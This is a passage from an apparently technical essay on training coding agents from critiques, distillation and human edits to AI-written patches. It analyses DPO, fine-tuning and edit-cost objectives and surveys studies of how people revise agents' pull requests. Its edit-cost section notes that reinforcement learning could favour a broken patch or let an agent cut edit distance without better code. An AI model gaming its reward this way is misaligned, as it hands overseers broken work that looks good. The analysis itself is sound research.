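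Even accurate comments can harm training. When Kara and Ersoy's critic wrote only "This step is correct" without repeating the step, the hinted model lowered the probability of the correct tokens. It tended to phrase the step differently when the original wording wasn't in view. A reviewer's "looks good to me" could have a similar effect. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that raw feedback about failures could make a model worse, because such feedback often indicates that an attempt failed without identifying the decision that caused it to fail. The paper suggests having the teacher write out the cause first.

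A teacher model's scores can also be wrong when no comment is involved. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) used a larger model to score a smaller model's answers token by token. The scores favoured the answer in 40.8 per cent of incorrect attempts and counted against it in 20.4 per cent of correct ones. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher succeeded 82 per cent of the time when it started a problem from the beginning, but only 29 per cent of the time when it continued from a long stretch of a student's faulty reasoning, often reaching the same wrong answer as the student. Its accuracy at identifying errors held steady, however, when it was asked to write a critique of the same work. This is some evidence for putting criticism into words before training on it.

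A training step towards a more successful teacher can still make a model less successful, as *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves. Suppose an agent writes a familiar correct function 50 per cent of the time, an unfamiliar correct one 1 per cent, and a faulty one 49 per cent. With a comment as a hint, the same model acts as the teacher, and its probabilities become 10, 50 and 40 per cent. The teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the agent 51. But one training step of size 1 on the agent's scores, using the loss above, lowers the agent's success rate to about 34 per cent. The step makes the familiar correct function much less likely, and because the agent almost never writes the unfamiliar one, most of the probability moves to the faulty function. With a fixed teacher, further steps would eventually bring the agent to 60 per cent. The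 ordinary reward that Cursor keeps alongside its hints would work against such a drop if the tests can detect the fault.

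## Human-edited code as demonstration, preference and cost

A maintainer who finds a fault in an agent's patch often fixes it without writing a comment. The record then holds the submitted patch *y* and the merged version *y′* but no explanation of the difference. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what a model can learn from such edits. Its theory covers any text an AI drafts and a person edits, including code, but its experiments use emails and summaries.

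A single edit supplies three training signals. The edited version demonstrates a good answer, the original and edited versions form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is a cost that the model can learn to reduce.

### Three objectives from one edit

Suppose a log holds *n* edits, numbered *i* = 1 to *n*. We treat a model as a *policy* π, which assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to each possible answer *y* to a request *x*. Let π₀ be the policy of the agent that wrote the original answers.

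Learning from demonstrations is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The trainer looks for the policy that maximises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ log π(*y*ᵢ′ | *x*ᵢ).

For the preference pairs, Misra and colleagues use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains on pairs without building a separate model of what people like. It maximises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ log σ(*h*ᵢ), where *h*ᵢ = β [log(π(*y*ᵢ′ | *x*ᵢ) / π₀(*y*ᵢ′ | *x*ᵢ)) − log(π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π₀(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ))].

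Each fraction is a version's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If training starts from π₀, *h* is zero at first, and it grows as the model shifts probability from the agent's version to the human's. The function σ(*h*) = 1/(1 + e^−*h*) turns *h* into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number the trainer chooses.

The cost is the edit distance Δ(*y*, *y′*), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn *y* into *y′*. Training on it takes two stages. The trainer first fits a function *f* that predicts the cost of an answer, by minimising

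(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − Δ(*y*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ′))².

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that minimises the average, over the logged requests and the new policy's own answers, of

*f̄*(*x*ᵢ, *y*) + β log(π(*y* | *x*ᵢ) / π₀(*y* | *x*ᵢ)).

The second term discourages the model from drifting far from π₀. The function *f̄* is a pessimistic version of *f*. For each answer, it takes the highest prediction from all the cost functions that fit the log about equally well. Otherwise the model could exploit answers whose predicted cost is low only because the log contains nothing like them.

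The three methods also treat unedited patches differently. If a maintainer merges a patch unchanged, *y′* equals *y*. Fine-tuning then trains the agent to write the same patch again, the cost model records a cost of zero, and DPO gets no training signal because the two terms of *h* cancel.

### One fix and twelve renamed lines

Suppose the online shop wants discount codes to work up to and including their last day. The agent writes `<` where it needs `<=`, so every code stops working a day early. The maintainer corrects this and also renames a variable, because she finds the longer name clearer:

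```diff
-def checkout(total, code, today):
-    if today < code.last_day:
-        total -= code.amount
+def checkout(order_total, code, today):
+    if today <= code.last_day:
+        order_total -= code.amount
```

She makes the same name change once on each of ten more lines. The correction inserts one character, while the taste edit inserts six on each of twelve lines, or 72 in all.

Fine-tuning on the merged version teaches both edits, in proportions that depend on the probability the model already assigns to each. Suppose it gives `<=` a probability of 0.3, and the new name 0.02 at its first appearance and 0.97 at each of the 11 later uses, since models tend to repeat names already in the context. Training can then reduce the loss by at most 1.2 on the correction (−ln 0.3) and 4.2 on the renaming (−ln 0.02 − 11 ln 0.97). The renaming counts for about three and a half times as much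 as the correction, which is unfortunate but far better than 72 times.

DPO gives the two edits a single score, *h*, and scales each pair's influence on the model by σ(−*h*), which starts at 0.5. If the model learns the name first and *h* reaches 3, the scale falls to about 0.05, leaving the correction with about a tenth of its original influence. A model can therefore satisfy most of the objective by learning the maintainer's naming preference.

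The cost method has the worst problem. If the maintainer would always make the same two edits where they are needed, the agent's possible patches would cost:

| Agent's patch | Code works on its last day | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | No | 73 |
| Correction only | Yes | 72 |
| New name only | No | 1 |
| Both changes | Yes | 0 |

A broken patch with the preferred name has an edit distance of 1, and a working patch with the old name has an edit distance of 72. Reinforcement learning that used this distance as its cost would favour the broken patch. The agent could also reduce the distance by mentioning the variable on fewer lines, whether or not this improved the code. The distance also doesn't include the time it took to find the fault. The maintainer may have spent an hour tracing customers' complaints to that one character, and then renamed the variable in a few seconds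 with her editor.

Misra and colleagues count tokens instead of characters, which narrows the gap. If each name is one token, the renaming has an edit distance of 12 and the correction still has a distance of 1. In their experiments, they also divide the distance by the length of the agent's answer, so the same correction counts for less in a longer patch.

One remedy is to split the edit into two pairs, one for the correction and one for the renaming, so that the trainer can weight them separately or discard the renaming. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) tried this kind of splitting on answers to questions about documents. Annotators marked the passages they disliked in 277 answers and gave reasons, and a model rewrote those passages one at a time. This produced 1,303 pairs of successive versions, each pair differing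 by a single revision.

The team used human judgements to give the trained models Elo scores, in which a higher number means more wins. The model trained on single revisions scored 1,634, and one trained on only the original and final versions scored 1,612, a difference that chance could easily explain. A model trained on ordinary choices between two answers scored 1,465. Splitting the edits into single revisions therefore added little when every revision was supposed to be an improvement, but the case for it is stronger in code, where some edits may be unwanted.

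CH-Wang and colleagues also found that DPO could fail catastrophically on pairs made from single revisions. Earlier researchers had traced such failures partly to "likelihood displacement", in which the preferred version becomes less probable during training. This can happen because DPO rewards only the gap between the two versions' probabilities, which still widens if the other version's probability falls faster. For their main comparison, the team used validation tests to choose a different loss, designed for similar pairs. Code edits can produce very similar pairs, such as two patches that differ only in `<` and `<=`. A trainer who splits code edits must also keep all twelve renamed lines together, because the code will not run if only some of them are changed.

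### The balance assumption

To prove anything about these methods, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. Let *u*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a user who receives *y* turns it into *y′*, and let *C*(*x*, *y*) be the average edit distance when users receive *y*. The best policy, π\*, is the one that minimises the average of *C* plus the penalty for drifting from π₀. A standard result gives its form:

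π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(−*C*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, π\* takes the agent's own habits and makes each answer less likely the more editing it needs.

The balance assumption is that, for every request and every two answers,

*u*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *u*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = π\*(*y′* | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*).

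If the best policy would write version A nine times as often as version B, then a user who receives B is nine times as likely to change it to A as a user who receives A is to change it to B. This assumption leads to the *Bradley–Terry* model, the usual mathematical model of preferences, in which every answer has a score and the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The argument has four steps:

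1. The versions *y* and *y′* can form a pair in two ways. Either the agent writes *y* and the user changes it to *y′*, with probability π₀(*y* | *x*) *u*(*y′* | *x*, *y*), or the agent writes *y′* and the user changes it to *y*, with probability π₀(*y′* | *x*) *u*(*y* | *x*, *y′*).
2. The odds that *y′* is the preferred version are the first probability divided by the second.
3. By the balance assumption, those odds equal [π\*(*y′* | *x*)/π₀(*y′* | *x*)] ÷ [π\*(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)].
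4. Substituting the formula for π\* cancels both π₀ and *Z*. The odds become exp((*C*(*x*, *y*) − *C*(*x*, *y′*))/β), so the probability that *y′* is preferred is σ((*C*(*x*, *y*) − *C*(*x*, *y′*))/β).

The score of an answer is therefore −*C*/β. To illustrate the first three steps, suppose that π\* gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. For every 100 requests, the agent writes A 40 times and B 60 times. Users change B to A 45 per cent of the time and A to B 5 per cent of the time, which satisfies the assumption. The log then holds 27 pairs in which A wins and 2 in which B wins. The odds in favour of A are 13.5 to 1, which equals (0.9/0.4) ÷ (0.1/0.6).

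The last line of the derivation by Misra and colleagues leaves out the division by β. Their DPO objective multiplies by β, and at π\* the resulting *h* equals *C*(*x*, *y*) − *C*(*x*, *y′*). The objective and the assumption therefore agree only if β is 1. For any other value, DPO would train toward a different policy from π\* unless the trainer removed the multiplier from *h*.

The assumption is also a poor description of people who fix bugs, because it ties the strength of a preference to the length of the edit. If β is 10 and one version needs one character less editing than the other, the model predicts that people prefer it 52 per cent of the time. If the difference is 72 characters, the prediction rises to 99.9 per cent. Real maintainers would almost always change the faulty `<` to `<=` and almost never do the reverse, whatever they thought of the variable's name. DPO could still learn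 the correction from such data, because the pairs would clearly favour the corrected version, but the proof that it finds the policy needing the least editing would no longer apply.

Misra and colleagues give one worked example in which the assumption holds. In it, an imaginary user picks the best answer with a certain probability and otherwise picks one at random, without regard to what the agent wrote. The example proves that the assumption is consistent, but few people edit code that way.

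### When each method should work best

The theory's second assumption about users is that, whatever the agent writes, they turn it into the best answer with probability at least γ. A user who makes a few improvements and stops has a lower γ than one who keeps editing until the answer is the best it can be.

With enough data, fine-tuning teaches the agent to produce answers like people's edited ones, which may still be worse than the best answers. The proof measures the distance between two policies as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of answers. Editing reduces the distance to the best policy to at most 1 − γ times its original value. If the agent starts at a distance of 0.6 and γ is 0.5, the edited answers are at most 0.3 away. More edits of the same quality do not remove the remaining error, so fine-tuning suits cases where the agent is already good or its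 users edit thoroughly.

DPO has no such floor, because it learns from the direction of an edit, and a half-finished improvement is still in the right direction. But the log must cover the differences between the policies the trainer chooses among, and the amount of data that guarantees success rises steeply as those policies move away from π₀. The bound contains the factor 1/σ′(−*V*)², where σ′ is the slope of σ and *V* limits how far *h* can move. Raising *V* from 1 to 5 multiplies that factor by about 870.

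The cost method's guarantee does not use the balance assumption, which is an advantage because that assumption is so doubtful for code. The guarantee does require a cost function simple enough to learn and an agent that already writes the best answers reasonably often. If π\* always gives one particular answer, the relevant factor in the bound is 2 when the agent gives that answer half the time, and 100 when the agent gives it one time in a hundred.

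All three bounds give an amount of data that is enough, though a method may need less. Comparing them suggests which method to try but doesn't prove that one will beat another on a given project.

### Simulated editors and a choice between models

Misra and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. They simulated the editors with the 32-billion-parameter language model Qwen 3. It received a list of preferences for each type of article, such as bullet points or a professional greeting, and edited the agent's answers to fit. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, could not see the list and had to infer the preferences from the edits. The logs contained 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for each kind of editor.

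A thorough editor acted on every preference in the list, while a partial editor, representing a lower γ, acted on a random selection each time. The final test always used thorough editors and covered 200 requests. The team ran everything three times. The table gives the average edit distance per token of the agent's answer, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
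|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, the results of fine-tuning depended heavily on how thorough the editors in the training data were. On summaries, fine-tuning almost halved the amount of editing when the editors were thorough but barely reduced it when they were partial. DPO did better than fine-tuning with both sets of partial editors. With thorough editors, however, it made summaries worse than no training did, which the theory does not explain. Models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the team cut off every method's answers where they began to repeat.

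Adding the two objectives together worked very well on summaries and poorly on emails from partial editors. (The paper's formula minimises the sum, but both parts are quantities to maximise.) The team did not test the cost method, which is a third of the theory, because it was hard to implement.

Since no method won everywhere, Misra and colleagues also tried choosing a model during use. A *bandit* algorithm, named after slot machines, has to choose repeatedly between options while it is still learning how good they are. After trying each trained model once, theirs picked the model with the lowest value of

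average cost so far − α √(log *t* / *N*),

where *t* is the number of the current request, *N* is how often the algorithm has used that model, and α sets how much it explores. For instance, suppose that α is 0.3 and *t* is 100. A model used 60 times with an average cost of 0.30 gets a value of 0.22. A model used 10 times with an average cost of 0.40 gets 0.20, so the algorithm tries it again despite its worse record.

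The bandit was not the best method in any column, but it never did very badly. Its largest shortfall from the best method was 0.159 on average, practically the same as the combined objective's 0.161. With a different simulated editor, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the shortfalls were 0.086 for the bandit and 0.096 for the combined objective. The bandit may be more useful where a company can't predict who its users will be.

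A software project could use the same algorithm to choose between coding models, but collecting 200 agent pull requests at four a week would take almost a year. The bandit would also select whichever model's patches people changed least, which might be the model with the best code or one whose long patches nobody read closely.

### Where merged patches break the assumption

The designer's late request for rounding in the shop shows one way the balance assumption can fail. The maintainer edited in response to a new request, *x*₂, but the log records her edits under the original *x*. Her edits might satisfy the assumption for *x*₂ and still violate it for *x*.

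Maintainers also stop when a patch is good enough to merge. The partial editors in the experiments stopped early too, but they chose at random which wishes to act on, so the log covered every wish. A maintainer in a hurry may fix crashes every time and never add a missing test. If nobody turns a patch into the best version, γ is zero, and the bound for fine-tuning does not guarantee any improvement on the original agent. Partial editing also changes which policy counts as best, because the theory defines the best policy as the one that needs the least editing. A flaw that no one repairs adds nothing to *C*, so the best policy can still have that flaw.

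Several people may edit code in the same project, and their edits may not fit a single ranking. Suppose one maintainer changes `total` to `order_total`, a second changes `order_total` to `amount_due`, and a third changes `amount_due` back to `total`. To fit all three edits, a Bradley–Terry model would have to score each name higher than the one it replaced, which is impossible because the edits form a cycle. This can happen even if each maintainer is consistent. A trainer who recorded who made each edit could fit each person's preferences separately, but would have less data for each fit.

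Rejected patches cause a different problem, because the theory assumes that every answer receives an edit, even an empty one. A rejected pull request has no *y′* and therefore no distance, so a trainer must either leave it out or invent a cost for rejection.

### Meta's weekly corrections

Meta has begun collecting corrections to an agent's code on a large scale. The Information's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI in Coding*, published in August 2026, describes an internal memo by Maher Saba, the vice president who runs Meta's Applied AI Engineering organisation. In July, Saba asked engineers across the company to produce at least one diff a week with MetaCode, Meta's in-house coding agent. When the model gets something wrong, the company encourages them to fix the code and submit the correction. Engineers earn coloured badges on their internal profiles based on how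 many changes they contribute. Meta also hopes to spend less on rival coding tools.

According to the memo, MetaCode had roughly 7,000 weekly active users, and employees' corrections had led to more than 800 fixes to the system. If each of those users submitted one diff a week, Meta would have 18,000 in under three weeks. Its contract workers took 14 weeks to bring the earlier collection of comments and patches to that size, though they also judged whether each pair was fit for training. The 800 fixes were changes to "the system", which could include the tools and instructions around the model as well as the model itself, so the figure is not a count of corrected diffs.

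Saba credited engineers' use and feedback with improving the coding ability of Muse Spark 1.1, and said Meta would use the same corrections later to train a model known internally as Watermelon. According to the memo, the fixes also raised MetaCode's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* is dated 9 July 2026, so most of the feedback that helped that model must have come before the weekly request could have had much effect.

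It is hard to judge how much the corrections helped, because Meta changed other parts of its training at about the same time. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that, for Muse Spark 1.2, it greatly increased the computing power spent on training for coding tasks and used a wider range of training environments. Meta also trained the model together with its coding agent, Muse Code. It has not published a comparison with a model trained without the corrections. A spokesperson told The Information only that using AI to help employees with their daily work is a priority.

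Meta also has not said how it trains on a correction. The corrected diff could serve as a demonstration, as the better half of a preference pair or as a measure of cost, and the discount-code example shows how much that choice can matter. Meta has not said what happens to patches that engineers throw away, or whether anyone separates corrections from scope changes and taste edits, as its annotators did for the earlier collection.

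The weekly target may also affect the quality of the data. Misra and colleagues expect edits to be reasonably good because users have a stake in the result. But an engineer who needs one more diff by Friday may pick a small task on which the agent is unlikely to fail, and badges that count changes reward the same choice. The log would then contain many easy successes and few of the hard failures that Meta most needs its engineers to correct.

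## What people change in AI patches and why

How often engineers make corrections, scope changes and taste edits determines how much it matters whether Meta separates corrections from the other two. Researchers have mostly counted what an edit did to the code, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or tidying the layout, which is easier to count. Those counts are useful, but people can make the same change for different reasons, and sometimes an agent made the change.

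### Revisions to Claude Code's pull requests

Watanabe and colleagues searched GitHub for pull requests whose descriptions contained the words "Generated with Claude Code". They kept 567 from the tool's first two months, late February to the end of April 2025, and compared them with 567 pull requests without those words, by the same authors in the same projects. Maintainers merged 475 of the Claude Code pull requests (83.8 per cent) and 516 of the others (91.0 per cent).

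Of the 92 rejected agent pull requests, 59 had no explanation. In eleven cases the project had chosen another solution, and five pull requests existed only to trigger automated checks. The researchers traced four rejections to technical faults. Labeling all 92 as bad code for training would therefore be a guess in most cases.

Among the merged pull requests, 54.9 per cent of Claude Code's and 58.5 per cent of the human ones needed no revision, a difference that chance could explain. A pull request counted as needing no revision if it contained a single commit when it was merged. Claude Code often runs on a developer's own machine, so the developer may fix its code before the first commit, and GitHub then has no record of the fix.

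The other 214 agent pull requests had later commits. Two of the researchers read these commits and labelled what they changed.

| Change made after submission | Share of the 214 revised pull requests |
|---|---|
| Bug fix | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Refactoring (new structure, same behaviour) | 27.1% |
| Style | 23.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 21.0% |
| Tests | 16.4% |
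| New feature | 15.4% |
| Build settings | 14.0% |
| Settings for automated checks | 7.0% |
| Performance | 1.4% |

The shares add up to about 200 per cent because the average pull request received two labels. The labels are rather uncertain because the two researchers initially agreed on 64.1 per cent of them. One researcher then proposed how to settle the rest.

Whether an edit is a bug fix, a new feature or a style change doesn't always show whether it was a correction, a change of scope or a matter of taste. One "new feature" edit added support for multi-line comments to a tool for reviewing pull requests, where the agent had built a basic version. Watanabe and colleagues describe this as something the agent missed, but it was a scope change if the original request asked only for the basic version. One housekeeping edit raised a version number from "alpha01" to "alpha02" for a new release,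 which the agent may have had no reason to expect. Some style edits removed unused imports that an automatic checker had flagged, and these were corrections if the project required code to pass that checker without warnings.

Claude helped write some of what the study's summary calls "human revisions". In 88 of the 214 revised pull requests, at least one later commit was marked as co-authored by Claude. These commits made up 298 of the 873 revisions, or 34.1 per cent. The study doesn't report the kinds of change separately for people and for Claude, so the 47.7 per cent can't be read as the rate at which people fixed the agent's bugs.

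The figures give a rough range. If a person also contributed to the revisions in all 88 of those pull requests, 54.9 per cent of merged pull requests had no human revision. If Claude made all of those revisions, the share rises to (261 + 88) ÷ 475, or 73.5 per cent. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* counted only developers' own changes, across four agents, and found that on average 74.1 per cent of accepted pull requests had none. The two studies cover different agents, so the close match may be partly coincidence. Both studies' figures also depend on markers that developers can leave out, for example by committing Claude's code themselves.

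A commit written by Claude may still reflect a human judgement, because the maintainer may have told Claude what was wrong. That feedback would be in the conversation with the agent, which a pull request usually doesn't include.

### Deleted code and missing replacements

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations between developers and coding agents. Developers opted in by installing a tool from Entire.io that logs each session and links it to the resulting commits. The September 2026 version of the dataset has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with over 229,000 user messages.

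To find out what happened to the agents' code, the researchers replayed every file edit in order, tagged each line with its source, and compared the result with what the developer committed. This was possible only for the 47.7 per cent of sessions that they could match clearly to commits, and they left out sessions in which the agent wrote none of the committed code.

| Fate of the lines that agents wrote | All these sessions | Agent wrote under 99% of the commit | Agent wrote at least 99% |
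|---|---|---|---|
| Survived into the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent overwrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Human overwrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Human deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

(Baumann and colleagues don't print the shares that humans overwrote. The figures here are what remains after subtracting the other three.)

People deleted about eleven times as many of the agents' lines as they rewrote. This makes preference pairs harder to collect, because only a rewritten line comes with a better version. Suppose the online shop's agent, asked for an average rating, also writes a function that exports all the ratings to a spreadsheet, and the maintainer deletes it. She might not want an export, or she might plan to write one that works differently. In either case, a pair that ranks no code above the function teaches the model to write less.

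Deleted code that reappeared elsewhere in a different form would count as replaced, so the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases the code didn't come back in any form, in four it came back with few changes, and in the other four the committed code had some similarity to it.

Lines that the agent overwrote are a promising training signal. Baumann and colleagues explain that an agent usually rewrites its own code because the user objected and told it to, so the log contains the first version, the objection and the second version. Users pushed back in this way in 45.7 per cent of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5 per cent. The users in these sessions mostly corrected agents by talking to them, so a dataset that keeps only code typed by people would miss most of the corrections.

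### Survival as a measure of quality

The surviving 59.4 per cent is not necessarily good code, because a user who commits everything without reading it produces a survival rate of 100 per cent. More code survived in sessions where the agent wrote nearly the whole commit, but those commits also introduced more security vulnerabilities. Semgrep, an automatic scanner, detected 0.47 per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything.

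This doesn't prove users were careless. They may have given the agent riskier work, and they objected to its output about as often as other users did. They may have judged the running program without looking closely at the code. But the survival of code isn't a substitute for checking it.

The 59.4 per cent figure may also be too high, because a developer who abandons an agent's work entirely never commits the log. In the April 2026 version of the dataset, the rate was 44.3 per cent. Better agents may explain the difference, but the two figures also describe different groups of users. Between the two versions, the number of repositories more than tripled and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85 to 69 per cent.

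Merged code can still be removed soon afterwards. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, tracked functions and classes introduced by pull requests. Later commits removed 7.33 per cent of those from agents and 4.10 per cent of those from people. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that this is because agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly anyway.

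*Will It Survive?* (2026), by contrast, followed 648,959 lines from merged pull requests and found that, at any given time, an unmodified line written by an agent was about 17 per cent less likely to be modified next than a human's line in the same repository. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares several such studies and argues that the result depends on choices such as whether to count lines, files or pull requests. Survival after the merge is therefore an unreliable training signal, at least until researchers agree on how to measure it.

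*Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found that 48 per cent of the references people made to agents' earlier pull requests were to add or update functionality. Many of those people were building on the agent's code, so a trainer who counted every later change as a correction would penalise useful code.

### Edits to completions

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) studies edits at a much finer scale. Its data comes from a VS Code extension that offers AI completions and, with users' consent, saves the file whenever they pause for a second. The dataset has 53,614 pairs of earlier and later code from 1,141 developers.

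These are edits to completions, not to agents' patches. The completions were typically only 97 characters long and came from 20 models dating from 2024 and early 2025. The pairs come from just 5,831 completions, one of which had 424 saved versions, so a few long editing histories account for many of the pairs.

A language model sorted the edits into four types and agreed with human raters 94 per cent of the time on a sample of 120. Changes to what the code does made up 56 per cent. Improvements to quality were 14 per cent, customisation was 10 per cent, and removal of the completion was 9 per cent. (These add up to 89 per cent. The instructions also allowed a label for unchanged lines, which may account for the rest.)

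These types can't stand in for reasons because of how the model was told to assign them. If a line could fit two types, the model had to choose the change in functionality, which raises that type's share. Fixing a missing bracket that stopped the program from running counted as a quality improvement, as did adding a comment. A changed number counted as customisation even if the old number was wrong. The largest group includes both repaired logic and new functions, so it mixes corrections with changes in scope.

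The timing of an edit is weak evidence of whether it corrects a completion or belongs to new work. On average, developers removed completions after 24 minutes, improved their quality after 28, and changed their functionality after 59. Edits made an hour later are more likely to belong to new work, though some faults also take that long to find.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether models could infer what a developer wanted from a single edit. They gave each model a completion and the developer's first change to it, and asked it to predict the final version. They used 15 purpose-written problems because real edits have no agreed right answer. A prediction got no credit if it undid the developer's edit, a little if it kept the edit but went no further, and full credit if it made the remaining changes the developer wanted.

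The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1, and the best of six small models fine-tuned on the real edits scored 0.53. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 15 problems. In 71 per cent of the errors by large, general models, the model had undone the developer's edit and restored something closer to the original completion, reversing the preference that the edit expressed.

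The small models learned some kinds of edit much better than others. On the 15 problems, fine-tuning raised the similarity between their predictions and the right answers by 0.32 for customisation and 0.30 for quality, but only 0.07 for functionality. The gap was smaller on real edits. Customisation includes renaming variables, so a model trained on unsorted edits may learn its users' preferences sooner than their bug fixes.

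### Blocks that the tests do not need

None of these studies checked whether an edit was necessary. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) of Microsoft checked this for agent-written code. They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models running in GitHub's command-line agent and split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They then removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. A block counted as needed if the tests failed without it.

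In one worked example, a function called `parse_date` crashes on an empty string instead of returning `None`. The agent's patch has four blocks: an input type check, a debug logging line, the actual fix, and a variable rename. Only the fix causes a test to fail when removed, so one block in four is needed and the patch scores 0.25.

On SWE-bench Verified, the typical agent patch changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer's, but 61 per cent of the extra edits were tests and 13 per cent were documentation. For code alone, agents left slightly less that the tests didn't need, with an average score of 0.887 compared with 0.864 for developers. On the second benchmark, DeepSWE, agents scored 0.797 and developers 0.785.

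Judged by the tests, 33 per cent of all the developers' blocks were unneeded. The average per patch is much lower because many patches have only one block, and removing it restores the original bug. Experienced developers are unlikely to have written that much pointless code, so the tests probably don't cover what many of these blocks do.

Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write short scripts that called the changed code with other inputs. They ran each script on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's real fix. They counted the block as needed after all if removing it changed the output and the developer's fix behaved like the full patch. By this standard, only 3 per cent of the developers' blocks were unneeded.

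| A block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| the tests fail without it, or it makes the code behave like the developer's fix | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes the scripts' output at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The measure in the middle row, where developers come out ahead, favours them by design. The developer's own patch is the fix that patches are compared with, so every block in it that changes the output counts as needed, while an agent's block has to match the developer's choices. Agents and developers probably write similar amounts of unneeded code, and which group writes less depends on how "unneeded" is defined.

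The researchers also tried to remove the unneeded code automatically. An agent at work doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests, so they used the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones, and deleted any block whose removal left all of these tests passing. They could apply this method to 2,495 patches. It found 67.3 per cent of the unneeded code, but only 46.3 per cent of the 863 blocks it deleted were unneeded by the second standard in the table. After the deletions, 10.9 per cent of the patches no longer solved their task.

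Most of the wrongly deleted blocks were removed because they handled situations that neither set of tests covered. The online shop's check for an empty list would also be deleted if no test used a product without ratings.

Asking the agent to justify each block and drop those it couldn't justify was safer but less thorough. Of the blocks agents dropped, 65.7 per cent were unneeded, and only 1.8 per cent of the patches broke, but the agents found just 35.5 per cent of the unneeded code.

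Goel and colleagues recommend removing code that the tests don't need from training examples before fine-tuning. Their own results are a reason for caution, since this could remove the empty-list check and train the model on the version that crashes. The experiment is still very useful for studying human edits, because removing an edit and rerunning the tests gives one piece of evidence about why somebody made it.

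### A procedure for sorting edits

Other evidence can fill some of the gaps that tests leave. The following procedure combines test results with this evidence to label each edit as a correction, a scope change, a taste edit or undecided.

1. **Check who wrote the commit.** Set aside revisions by an agent unless a log shows that a person asked for them.
2. **Split the commit into separate edits.** Each edit should leave working code when it is removed, so a renamed variable counts as one edit. Goel and colleagues merge blocks that are separated by a single unchanged line, which is too coarse for this purpose, because one small function can contain several unrelated edits.
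3. **Run a formatter on the agent's version.** A formatter is a program that rearranges the layout of code without changing what it does. If it produces the same edit, the edit is only layout. It was a correction if the project already required that layout when the agent began, and a taste edit otherwise.
4. **Look for a written reason, and check its date.** The original request and the project's existing rules support a correction. A wish that first appears later supports a scope change. A late comment needs careful reading, though, since "this crashes" describes a fault that was there from the start.
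5. **Run the tests with and without the edit.** Remove the edit from the final version and see whether a test fails. Then add the edit by itself to the agent's version and see whether a failing test passes. The second run helps when two edits guard against the same fault, because removing either one from the final version leaves the tests passing. A failing test supports a correction only if the original request called for the behaviour it checks.
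6. **Leave the edit undecided if the evidence is missing or contradictory.** An edit that nobody explained or tested isn't necessarily a matter of taste.

Step 3 misses renames because a formatter doesn't change names. A program can detect many renames by replacing every name in both versions with a placeholder and comparing the results. Step 4 covers whether the old name was acceptable.

Step 4 works better with session logs than with pull requests, because the logs record when the user asked for each thing. According to a language model's labels of the SWE-chat sessions, the user changed the goal partway through in 4.6 per cent of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0 per cent of the others. Smaller additions to a request are probably far more common.

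Researchers can also easily link an edit to the wrong cause. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that repaired an agent's earlier, merged work. They found that 22.9 per cent of the agents' merged pull requests were followed within 30 days by one that was labelled as a fix and touched one of the same files. When they used a language model, which they had tested against human judgements, to check whether the fix concerned the agent's change, the share fell to 4.5 per cent. A rule based only on the label and shared files would therefore have been wrong about four times in five. The same agent wrote most of the confirmed fixes.

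### Five edits in one commit

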